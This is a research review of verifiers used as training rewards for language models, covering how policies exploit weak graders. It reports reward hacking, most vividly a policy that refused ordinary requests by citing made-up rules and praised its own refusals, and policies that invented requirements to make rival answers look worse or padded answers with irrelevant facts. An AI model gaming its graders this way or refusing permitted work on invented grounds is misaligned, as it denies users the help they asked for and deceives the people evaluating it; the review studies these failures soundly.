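Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether the capability gap drives exploitation. Kenton and colleagues weakened a verifier that the policy was already overtaking, and exploitation came sooner. However, weakening a verifier both widens the gap and lowers the verifier's own ability, so either change could explain the result. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same weak rubric verifier for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and found that undeserved credit grew equally for all three, which counts against the gap explanation.

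The best evidence for the gap account comes from creative writing. Raychev and colleagues trained four policies with the same 4B verifier, which reasoned before choosing between stories. The 8B policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4B policy at about step 320, while two smaller policies were still near their best at the end of training. But these were single runs, and the 8B policy also reached the highest peak, so it may simply have learned faster. Larger policies did not decline early under a 4B verifier that answered without reasoning.

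### What size and family change

Within each family that Wang tested, the larger verifier was harder to exploit, but size was a poor predictor across families. With the 0.5B policy, the fooled fraction levelled off at 0.37 for the 7B Qwen verifier, 0.67 for the 8B Llama verifier and 0.85 for the 7B OLMo verifier. The OLMo verifier did no better than a Qwen verifier less than half its size. Sharing a family with the policy did not obviously make the Qwen verifiers easier to fool, although verifiers in other work accepted more wrong answers when these resembled their own.

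AUC explains only part of this spread. The 8B Llama and 3B Qwen verifiers both had an AUC of 0.84, but their fooled fractions were 0.67 and 0.82. Wang looked for a better predictor by screening eight other measurements on the first eight pairings, but the most promising one predicted the fooled fraction less accurately than AUC when tested on three new verifiers. AUC may also work less well for verifiers trained to grade, since Lyu and colleagues found that such training made one verifier both more accurate and easier to exploit. Measuring AUC also requires known answers.

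Different model families can also share an error. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to teach models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". At ordinary settings, a verifier of similar size accepted too many wrong answers for the policy to learn caution, so Yue and Vance made the verifiers stricter.

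At the strictest setting, verifiers from four different developers rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The Llama policy then refused to name 89–98% of the former capitals it could previously name, but only 1–6% of present-day ones. A majority vote of five verifiers caused the same loss. These errors were false rejections, so the policy was not exploiting the verifiers, but switching to a verifier from another family would not have fixed the problem.

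Yue and Vance also used Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger model, as the verifier. It caused no such loss, but its knowledge corrected only about one in a hundred of the policy's answers to new questions. Even training with the answer key did no better. A reward can only reinforce answers that the policy already gives, and the verifier isn't available when the policy later answers new questions. On factual questions, then, a stronger verifier is useful mainly because it makes fewer harmful errors.

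The benefit of a larger verifier depends on the errors a smaller one would make. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4B policy with verifiers ranging from 0.6B to 14B parameters, and larger verifiers generally led to better stories, even when they were larger than the policy. Their reference verifier belonged to the same model family and had labelled the training data for the smaller verifiers, so human readers might see less improvement. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7B reward model raised the reward largely through longer answers. With a 72B reward model, answer lengths stayed much more stable and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher, but results on code barely changed.

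In *QUBRIC* (2026), by contrast, policies trained with a 32B verifier were about as good as those trained with a 235B verifier or a leading proprietary model. All three verifiers graded with rubrics, and the paper's explanation is that a verifier's reliability in applying a given rubric matters more than its general capability.

### A decisive experiment

An experiment to separate the accounts would have to vary the gap while holding constant the verifier's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. One could train policies of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters against the same verifier, giving each policy problems that it solves 40% of the time. The problems would also need to give the verifier the same AUC and starting false-positive rate for every policy. If the larger policies still exploited the verifier sooner and to a greater extent, that would strongly support the gap account.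 If all three exploited it equally, the policy's ability would not matter much in itself.

A second set of runs would test the effect of enlarging the policy and verifier together while keeping the gap between them constant. The gap should be the difference between how well the two models solve the problems themselves. Wang recorded the verifiers' own accuracy on the problems only for the final pairing and its comparison, and so had to calculate the gap from AUC.

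Wang says a stronger test needs to add at least three verifier sizes from two or more new families, a verifier smaller than the policy but from the same family, and a second task. The prompt and training recipe should stay the same. Larger policies may learn more per step, so it would help to compare policies at equal KL divergence as well as at equal steps. Each policy would also need a run with true rewards, to show that it had room to improve.

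Wang's whole study took about 67 GPU-hours, so testing many more small pairings would take little compute. Training policies that are clearly better than a competent verifier would take much more, and it matters most for the gap account.

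## Verifiers that reason for longer

The verifiers in Wang's pairings answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first. To get better verdicts, a developer can use a larger model or let the same model reason before it answers. Reasoning usually makes verdicts more accurate on fixed sets of responses. Training is a harder test, and the fullest evidence on it comes from Liu and colleagues. Their policies earned increasingly high scores from a much stronger grader, in at least one case by learning to fool it.

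### Ways to spend compute on a verdict

A reasoning verifier writes out its reasoning, called a trace, before it gives a score. When grading a response to the parent with the feverish baby, it might list what a safe answer must contain, then check the response for each item before scoring it. *Reward Reasoning Model* describes using more compute for grading, either by making the trace longer or by sampling several traces and combining their verdicts.

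Developers can use the same method to train a verifier to reason as they use to train models on mathematics, provided they know which verdicts are right. For *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 22,000 pairs of responses in which the better one was known. For mathematics problems, the worse response was a wrong solution, and for everyday requests it was a model's answer to a distorted version of the request. Verifiers often change their verdict when two responses swap places, so the verifier earned one of the rewards only if it picked the better response in both orders. The trained verifiers listed criteria, wrote their own answers for comparison, and rechecked the responses.

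Comparing responses in pairs is a third way to spend compute. *UniCreative* (2026) argues that a mark such as 8 out of 10 means little in creative writing without a fixed reference, whereas a verifier can still say which of two stories is better. In GRPO, the reward of a response can then be its win rate against the rest of its group:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{wins of response } i}{G - 1}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. If the comparisons in a group of eight are consistent, the best response wins all seven and the worst wins none, and their advantages are 1.53 and −1.53. These numbers stay the same even if all eight responses are equally good. A verifier that scores responses one at a time can at least give them all the same mark, but one that must choose will turn any slight bias into a training signal.

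Comparing every pair in a group of eight responses takes 28 comparisons. *Writing-RL* (2025) compares each response only once, against a fixed, high-quality response to the same request. It puts the policy's response second, since verifiers tend to favour whichever response comes first.

There is some evidence that pairwise grading reduces crude exploits. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained one policy with a verifier that compared pieces of writing and another with a reward model that only output a score. The policy trained with the verifier wrote responses that were 31% shorter and contained 86% less text explaining or praising the response itself. The two runs also used different training algorithms, so pairwise grading may not explain the whole difference.

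### Gains on fixed test sets

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen3 models as verifiers with reasoning switched on and off. The models had to pick the better of two responses in RewardBench, a standard test set. The table gives the accuracy of the 4B model.

| | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
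| Answer directly | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1 |
| Answer directly, three votes | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3 |
| Reason first | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8 |

Reasoning added 10.5 percentage points on average, and taking three votes added about one point but used more compute. Reasoning also made the verifier harder to sway with padding. When the researchers lengthened the worse response, the verifier's verdicts stayed consistent 83% of the time, compared with 74% without reasoning. But the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below the 50% expected from guessing on the hard chat and safety questions, with or without reasoning.

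The gains may be smaller when responses can't be checked against a correct answer. Whitehouse and colleagues tested their 70B verifier on two sets of response pairs, one with correct answers and one labeled by human preference. Training it to reason raised its accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9% on the first set, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on the second. Their 8B verifier, however, gained about four points on both.

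Even large numbers of votes add little. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a 27B verifier from DeepSeek write its own criteria, a critique and a score. Adding up the scores from 32 attempts raised its average benchmark result from 69.9 to 71.0, or to 72.8 when a second model filtered out the less reliable half of the attempts. The verifiers in *J1* gained at most about 1.5 points from a comparable number of votes, except on some individual tests, where they gained more.

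Voting among several attempts by one model often adds little because the attempts tend to go wrong together. *trajectory-judge* (2026) used a 14B verifier to look for faults in records of AI agents' work. Three votes took three times as long as one and brought no measurable gain. The vote missed 42 unsupported claims. All three attempts missed 32 of these, and in the other ten cases one attempt caught the fault but the other two outvoted it. Adding a second copy of the same verifier, trained from a different random seed, barely helps either. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the second copy added the equivalent of 0.11 independent votes.

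Voting averages out a verifier's random errors, which a policy can tolerate fairly well during training, but leaves the systematic errors, which the policy can exploit.

Reasoning can also make a verifier accept more responses that it should reject. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave verifiers the correct answer and tested them on responses with no content, such as a single punctuation mark. When the verifiers reasoned and took five votes, the false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for a 72B model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for a 7B model. On grade-school arithmetic, the 7B model's rate rose from 13% to 88%.

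Verifiers with similar benchmark scores can also differ in how well they work in practice. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) reports that small verifiers did about as well as large ones on RewardBench, but did worse when used to choose among a model's responses.

### Training with and without reasoning

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, tested reasoning verifiers in full training runs on a broad mix of chatbot requests. Their reference verifier was gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce these scores, using about 164,000 examples. Some learned to output a score directly. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, also learned to imitate the reference verifier's reasoning traces, and were then trained with GRPO, which gave higher rewards for scores closer to the reference scores.

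The researchers used these verifiers to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the reference verifier graded each policy on 1,000 held-out requests. Unlike the mathematics experiments, this one covers requests that have no answer key, but the reference verifier is itself a language model and can be wrong.

All the policies exploited the verifiers that did not reason. Most of them reached the maximum reward of 9, while their scores from the reference verifier eventually fell. With larger verifiers, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14B verifier. KL penalties of four strengths did not prevent this either.

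With the 4B and 8B reasoning verifiers, the policies again came close to the maximum reward, but this time the reference verifier's scores rose too, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained with a 1.7B reasoning verifier reached a higher peak score than those trained with the 1.7B verifier that did not reason, and exploited their verifier less severely, but their scores still declined after the peak.

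Liu and colleagues then varied how the verifiers worked. The table shows each verifier's agreement with the reference verifier on a fixed set of responses, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Verifier | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar exploitation |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
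| 8B, reasoning, about 982 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Lower on average than with 982 tokens |
| 8B, reasoning, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | More severe exploitation than with 200 tokens |
| 4B, reasoning, never saw the reference traces | 85.1 | Similar exploitation to no reasoning |
| 8B, reasoning, never saw the reference traces | 86.0 | Similar exploitation to no reasoning |

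A verifier's agreement with the reference verifier did not reliably predict what happened in training. Policies exploited the verifier with the highest agreement, which did not reason but received rubrics that the reference verifier had written for each request. The 4B reasoning verifier agreed with the reference verifier less often than the 14B verifier without reasoning, yet the policies trained with it kept gaining. In Wang's experiments, verifiers that did better on a fixed test were harder to exploit, but none of them reasoned.

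Verifiers that wrote reasoning traces of about 200 tokens led to better policies than those that wrote 43 tokens, and verifiers that wrote 982 tokens did better still. The 43-token verifier was also trained on fewer examples, about 125,000 compared with 165,000 for the 200-token one, which may partly explain why it did worse.

Verifiers that reasoned also had to be trained to imitate the reference verifier's traces. Those that learned to reason only through GRPO, with the reference scores as the target, failed in much the same way as verifiers that did not reason. For the 4B model, the two kinds of training produced almost the same agreement, 85.1 and 85.9, but only the verifier trained on the traces avoided this failure.

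In another run, the verifier was the original Qwen3-4B, which reasoned about each response but had not been trained on the reference verifier's verdicts. It soon gave the policies higher rewards, but the reference verifier scored them little better than before. Many developers use an off-the-shelf model in this way, so this result may be more relevant to them than the rising curves.

### What the leading policy had learned

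Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning verifier, and all of them followed the same strategy. The policy declined the user's request, cited a rule it had made up to forbid that particular request, and added an assessment that praised the refusal.

One user asked for a short essay about habits that lead to success, and the response was a refusal. The reference verifier, gpt-oss-120b, gave the refusal a 9. Its reasoning did not expose the false premise that a policy forbade such essays, and used it to justify the refusal. The trace also described the response as containing nothing adversarial.

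The verifier's instructions already told it to watch for responses designed to win high scores and to give them very low marks. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times, adding rules aimed at this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The exploit also worked on a grader that had played no part in the experiment. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared each response with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's 250 creative-writing requests, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored 39.1% on 500 harder requests, many about software and mathematics. The Qwen policies scored much lower on the benchmark, so an exploit that works on one grader does not always work on another.

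### Pairwise grading and its exploits

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 8B verifiers that compared responses in pairs. The reasoning verifier agreed with the reference verifier 94.8% of the time, and the one without reasoning 90.0%. The Llama policy exploited the verifier without reasoning, while the policy trained with the reasoning verifier kept improving when the reference verifier compared its responses with GPT-4o's.

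This second policy did even better on Arena-Hard-V2, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests, where o3 scored 86.8%. These scores include the benchmark's style correction. Without it, the policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%, higher than every other model in the comparison.

The responses were again deceptive. The policy made up requirements that its own response met and the other might not, and added them to the user's request. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and marked the other response down. Pairwise grading thus gave the policy a second way to win, by making the other response look worse.

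On the benchmark's harder requests, GPT-4.1 was instructed to write its own answer before judging. The version of Zhou's arithmetic verifier that failed had a similar instruction. The stricter rule that worked for arithmetic does not suit requests with many good answers.

### The cost of a verdict

The 8B verifier with the longest reasoning traces wrote 982 tokens on average, compared with one digit for a verifier without reasoning. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, or 7,680 GPU-hours, and the verifier used half of that. Training the verifier beforehand took roughly another 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, based on the times they report for each stage.

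Pairwise grading took about six times as long on the same hardware. A group of eight responses has 28 pairs, so the verifier has to read 56 responses instead of eight and write 28 traces. At that rate, 1,200 steps would take a month, and the researchers did not attempt larger pairwise experiments.

A small verifier that reasons can still need less compute than a larger one that doesn't. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. To grade 1,000 tokens of instructions, request and response, a 14B verifier without reasoning needs about 28 trillion operations. A 4B verifier that reads the same text and writes a 982-token trace needs about 16 trillion. The saving in time is smaller, because a model can read many tokens at once but writes them one by one. By the reference verifier's scores, the 4B reasoning verifier was clearly the better use of compute,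 but those scores are hard to trust because of what the leading policy trained with it had learned.

### More useful training or shared errors

These results may mean that longer reasoning by the verifier supports more training. Policies did better as the traces grew from 43 to 982 tokens, and even the 1.7B verifier allowed a higher peak when it reasoned. Liu and colleagues take the sudden jump in scores as a sign that the policies had discovered an effective strategy. The scores had also risen for hundreds of steps before the jump, and some of that rise may have been real improvement.

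The other reading is that the policy still exploited the verifier that reasons, but mostly through errors that the reference verifier also makes. Suppose there are 100 kinds of bad response, and a verifier without reasoning accepts 30 of them, including 10 that the reference verifier also accepts. If the policy exploits one of the 30 at random, the reference verifier will accept it one time in three. Now suppose that a verifier trained on the reference traces accepts only 12 kinds, including the same 10. The reference verifier will then accept a random exploit five times in six, so the scores it gives will probably keep rising whether or not the responses improve.

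The experiment with the traces fits this second reading. The reference verifier gave high scores to policies trained with verifiers that had imitated its reasoning, but not to policies trained with verifiers that had learned to reason without its traces. Imitation may have passed on the reference verifier's mistakes along with its skill, or it may have produced better verifiers. The agreement scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

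The success against GPT-4.1 suggests that the shared errors extend beyond one model, though OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b. A grader from another company might not have shared these errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between models from the same company.

Both readings can be right about different parts of a run. A verifier that reasons may reject the crude exploits that a policy produces often and miss only those it produces rarely. Exploitation would then start later, as the exposure calculation by Lyu and colleagues predicts for rare patterns, and the eventual exploit would be one that other models also miss. People would need to grade the policy's responses from before the jump to find out how much useful training the delay allows. The later responses would be easy for them to grade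 because the requested essay is missing. A longer trace lets the verifier reason more about the same text, but nothing in that text could confirm that the rule against essays existed.

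## Verifiers that retrieve evidence

A verifier that can search is able to check claims against sources instead of relying on its memory. If a response tells a parent to give a feverish baby aspirin, the verifier can find medical pages that warn against it. Several research groups have built training rewards from such searches, mostly to make policies more accurate in long answers such as biographies and explanations.

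### Scoring a response claim by claim

VeriScore began as a way to measure factuality and later became a training reward. It scores a response in four steps:

1. A language model picks out the claims that evidence could confirm. "Babies under three months with a temperature of 38°C need to see a doctor, and aspirin will safely bring the fever down" contains two. "I hope she feels better soon" contains none.
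2. A search engine looks up each claim and returns about ten results.
3. A language model reads the results and decides whether they support the claim.
4. A program divides the number of supported claims, $S$, by the total number of claims, $T$. This is the response's *precision*, which is 1/2 here.

A policy can raise its precision by making fewer claims. A short answer with five claims, all supported by evidence, has a precision of 1. A longer answer with 18 of its 20 claims supported has a precision of only 0.9, although it contains more than three times as many supported claims. In a group with one such short answer and seven of the longer ones, GRPO gives the short answer an advantage of 2.65, the maximum for a group of eight.

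### Adding detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which first appeared in August 2025, added two terms to make up for this:

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu B$$

The second term rewards detail. In the third, $B$ is 1 if a language model prefers the response to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The 1 in the first denominator avoids division by zero, but *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also favours answers with more claims.

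The table applies the formula to three made-up answers, with $\mu = 0.1$ and natural logarithms. The first two answers get the relevance bonus, but the third does not because it gives facts about something else.

| Answer | Precision | $S/(T+1)$ | Reward, $\lambda = 0$ | Reward, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 claims supported | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| 18 of 20 claims supported | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.25 |
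| 50 of 50 supported, off topic | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

The added 1 puts the 18-claim answer ahead of the short one. But the off-topic answer gets the highest reward with either value of $\lambda$, because the relevance bonus adds only as much reward as ten percentage points of precision. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw similar behavior in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a policy answered that he was an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law.

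They trained Llama-3.1-8B with different versions of this reward and tested the resulting models on six sets of questions that need long answers. GPT-4o judged how often their answers were better than the starting model's.

| Training reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
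| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The policy with the highest precision had the lowest win rate, because it padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. Even rewarding precision alone did not make answers less detailed, perhaps because of the 1 added in the reward formula. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose to reward precision and relevance in their main model.

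The final tests used different models from the ones that supplied the reward, so the gains are not specific to one verifier. But the tests still measured factuality with VeriScore, and no human checked the results.

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the method with about a tenth of the published training and found much smaller gains, with precision on biographies rising only from 35.8% to 36.9%. This is weak evidence about what the full training would do. More worryingly, 36% of the policy's biographies contained true claims that were irrelevant to the request. Amatya and colleagues tested five factuality methods, and for those that gave long answers, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points when irrelevant claims were not counted. Changing the source of evidence or the grading model affected the scores more than any of the training methods did.

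### Rewarding answers that nothing contradicts

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward. The verifier checks the whole response against eight retrieved passages, looking only for contradictions. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 otherwise, so padding an answer with true statements can't increase the reward.

Longer answers are also less likely to receive this reward. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of contradicting the evidence, independently of the others. An answer with five claims then receives the reward 59% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 12%. With 50 claims, all eight answers in a group would fail about 96% of the time, and those groups would give GRPO no training signal. *SEVA* (2026) describes the same loss of signal when training a model to check facts against sources.

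A KL penalty can keep the policy's answers from becoming too short. In one experiment, the policy earned rewards with short, uninformative answers when the penalty coefficient was 0.001, but not when it was 0.003.

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared several rewards on Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model judges the overall quality of answers.

| Training reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
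|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality, judged without retrieval | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| No contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Both rewards that used retrieval greatly reduced errors, while the general quality score slightly increased them in long answers. With the contradiction reward, the policy's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). On short questions, the policy learned to answer "I don't know", which also earns the reward because it contradicts nothing. It did this on 55% of the questions in one test, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%.

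The VeriScore reward in this comparison apparently had no relevance term, which may explain why overall quality fell so much. Retrieval alone also did not stop the policy from exploiting the verifier. When the verifier gave a factuality score from 0 to 10 instead of a yes-or-no verdict, the policy learned to write in styles that received higher scores.

The researchers also stopped training if performance on any of ten general benchmarks dropped by more than 10%. This was sensible, but it means the results don't show how long a policy could train on the contradiction reward before its answers got worse.

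Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) later compared the two rewards in *Only Say What You Know*. They trained four models with each reward and found almost no difference in their scores on five benchmarks, using a measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore | No contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
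| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Only Llama-3.1-8B gained much. The measure penalises a policy for leaving out correct claims, so it is less favourable to cautious answers than the error rates that Chen, Asai and colleagues reported. Luo and colleagues also used both rewards as baselines for their own method, so they may have spent less effort tuning them.

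### The cost of searching

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, measured the average cost of grading a response across 50 responses. FActScore is an older method that also checks claims one by one. The last row shows their own alternative.

| Reward | Time in series | Time in parallel | Searches | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 198 s | 10.6 s | 52 | 56,000 |
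| VeriScore | 235 s | 10.9 s | 33 | 336,000 |
| Prepared checklist and small truthfulness model | 57 s | 2.0 s | 0 | 1,500 |

At these rates, VeriScore would run about 10 million searches and its models would process more than 100 billion tokens in one pass through 20,000 prompts with 16 responses each.

Checking many claims at once makes verification faster but doesn't reduce the computation it requires. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sent their requests to the model in batches and ran searches without waiting for earlier ones to finish. This cut the time per response from about two minutes to under five seconds. The verifier still needed 32 GPUs, compared with 40 for the rest of the training run.

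Saving documents in advance reduces the work of grading. Before training, Chen, Asai and colleagues collected up to ten web pages for each prompt by searching for the text of an existing answer. During training, the verifier searched only those pages and checked each response in one pass rather than claim by claim. Grading was two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

But nobody knows in advance what the policy will write, and it may invent a detail that none of the saved pages mention. The verifier then finds no contradiction, so the invention is not penalized. The researchers also dropped prompts with fewer than three usable pages. This avoids unreliable verdicts but removes the obscure topics on which a policy may be most likely to make things up.

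Li, Wang and colleagues did all their searching before training. They sampled eight answers per question from the starting model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and turned the supported ones into a checklist. They also trained a small model to estimate whether other claims were true. The preparation took about 20 hours, and the results can be reused in later runs. However, the checklist gives no credit for a fact that was missing from all eight answers.

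In their experiments, rewarding only truthfulness raised precision on one benchmark from 0.44 to 0.72 but lowered recall, which measures how many correct facts the answers contain, from 0.66 to 0.37. With the checklist added to the reward, precision reached only 0.55, but recall was 0.68, slightly higher than before training.

### Verifiers for search agents

Search agents are policies that look things up themselves, so a verifier can check their answers against the pages they cite. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained such agents on questions with several hidden links. For example, a question might ask for a novel whose author taught at a university founded by a certain chemist. A language model breaks the question into single facts, and the verifier makes three checks:

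- The response names the people, places or works involved in each fact.
- The cited pages support the fact.
- The supported facts form a chain that leads to the agent's final answer.

The agent earns a bonus for the share of facts that pass all three checks, but only if its final answer is correct. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, a 30-billion-parameter agent scored 20.5% before reinforcement learning. Training that rewarded only correct answers lowered the score to 18.9% because the agent learned to take shortcuts. Adding the bonus raised the score to 24.8%.

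When a smaller agent could earn the bonus without a correct answer, its score fell from 14.1% before reinforcement learning to 13.3%. Under the original rule, which required a correct answer, it rose to 17.5%. Zhang and colleagues explain that when few answers in a group were correct, some wrong answers with good citations received positive advantages. The verifier seems to have been accurate, since it agreed with human checks on 95% of 164 facts. In an unverifiable domain, developers can't restrict the bonus to correct answers.

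Developers could instead use citations only to withhold rewards. *Step 3.5 Flash* gave zero reward to responses with fabricated citations on tasks without checkable answers. Good citations then let a response keep its reward but don't increase it.

For research reports, a verifier can also check whether the policy found the important facts. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, built lists of such facts by searching with reworded questions until they found nothing new. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier to judge whether a report supported each fact fully, partly or not at all. Its F1 score, which balances missed facts against false matches, was 0.72 on a validation set, close to the 0.74 of a 235-billion-parameter model. On reports by research agents, its score dropped to 0.57, compared with 0.61 for the large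 model.

Checking the facts therefore takes fairly little work, but building a list took one to two hours per question. Ma and colleagues have not trained a policy with this verifier. Another project, DR Tulu, updates its criteria during training.

### Comparing responses with a reference answer

A reference answer can be reused for every response to the same prompt, so it takes much less work than searching for evidence on each claim. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, gave 11 open models reference answers written by GPT-4o and asked them to choose the better of two responses. The models' agreement with human choices rose from 72.3% to 79.1%.

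Most of this gain required both the reference and clear instructions for using it. The new instructions without a reference gave 73.7%, and a reference with older instructions gave 74.0%. When the models wrote their own reference answers first, they reached only 73.3%. Weak models benefited most. Llama-3-8B improved from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B improved only from 85.2% to 85.9%.

Shi and colleagues then used this kind of grading in training. They paid about $40 for DeepSeek-V3 to write references for 60,000 prompts, and first trained Llama-3-8B to imitate them. The model then graded its own responses and was trained on the resulting preferences with DPO. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 53.9 to 67.5 when it graded without references, and to 73.1 when it graded with them. A Qwen model showed similar gains, though references helped it less on creative tasks.

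These references were not known to be correct. Training used a fixed set of preferences, so the policy had little chance to adapt to the verifier's mistakes. Language models also graded the final tests, and such tests can be very misleading. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, for example, refusals earned high scores.

### What searching can't settle

Those refusals cited a rule that the policy had made up. A search would probably find no page confirming the rule, but it might find none contradicting it either. In that case, VeriScore would count the rule as unsupported, while the contradiction reward would not penalize it. However, treating every unsupported claim as false can reject true claims, because a new hypothesis in a research plan or a detail about a particular patient may be true without appearing on any page.

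A response can also mislead through what it selects or emphasises. An answer to the parent might give ten accurate facts about fever but leave out the one danger sign that matters, or mention it only in the last line, and each claim would still pass. To catch this, the verifier needs a good checklist or has to judge relevance itself, and a policy may learn to exploit that judgement.

Sometimes an answer draws the wrong conclusion from correct facts. If a parent reports that a baby's temperature fell after a dose of paracetamol, it doesn't follow that the illness is mild. A search can confirm that paracetamol lowers fevers, but the verifier has to work out for itself whether the conclusion follows, especially if nobody has written about a similar case.

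Web pages can be wrong. If many sites repeat the same medical myth, a verifier that relies on them will accept it every time. This is a systematic error, so training can reinforce it. Limiting searches to trusted sources would help, but would leave more claims with no evidence for or against them.

The risk is greater when the policy chooses the sources. A verifier that reads only the cited pages can confirm that they support a claim, but it will miss better pages that contradict it. Zhang and colleagues limited agents to 20 cited pages so that they couldn't increase their reward by citing huge numbers of pages, but a single badly chosen page can be enough to support a false claim. The verifier could search for opposing evidence itself, but this would require many more searches per response.

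## Verifiers that run code and inspect the work

To confirm that a program runs or that an agent updated a spreadsheet, a verifier has to run the program or open the spreadsheet, because a web search can't show either. Verifiers that can do this grade fixed sets of work more accurately, sometimes by a wide margin. There is much less evidence about whether they stay accurate when a policy trains against them.

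### Training a verifier to use tools

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a verifier called TIR-Judge to write and run Python. It receives a request and one or more responses, but no reference answer. It reasons in text, writes code, reads the output and keeps reasoning until it reaches a verdict.

In one test, TIR-Judge compared two responses to a request for a letter in all capitals that used the letter O at least 40 times. It wrote a few lines of code, which counted 58 Os in the first response and 60 in the second but found lower-case letters in the second, so it correctly chose the first. An untrained Qwen3-8B without tools tried to count by reading, got 23 and 20, and chose the second.

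For training, Xu and colleagues used about 26,000 examples in which the better response was known. People had labelled some of them, and answer keys or simple programs settled others. The reward was

$$R = C\,(0.1 + 0.9\,F)$$

where $C$ is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. $F$ is 1 if the output follows the required format and the code runs without errors in at most three calls. A correct verdict that follows faulty code therefore earns 0.1, and a wrong verdict earns nothing.

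The table shows how often an eight-billion-parameter verifier picked the better of two responses.

| Verifier | Mixed reasoning tasks | Following instructions | Judging code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no tools | 65.5% | 61.3% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with Python, untrained | 65.7% | 52.5% | 54.9% |
| TIR-Judge, trained with Python | 75.7% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

Simply giving the model Python did not help, and on two of the three tests it made the verdicts worse. Training accounts for part of the later gain, so Xu and colleagues also trained a version on the same data with code execution switched off. The version with Python was more accurate than this one on reasoning and instruction-following but slightly less accurate on chat and safety.

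TIR-Judge could earn the full reward on safety and general helpfulness prompts only if it used no tools. It would therefore probably work much like a verifier without tools on a request like the one from the parent with the feverish baby.

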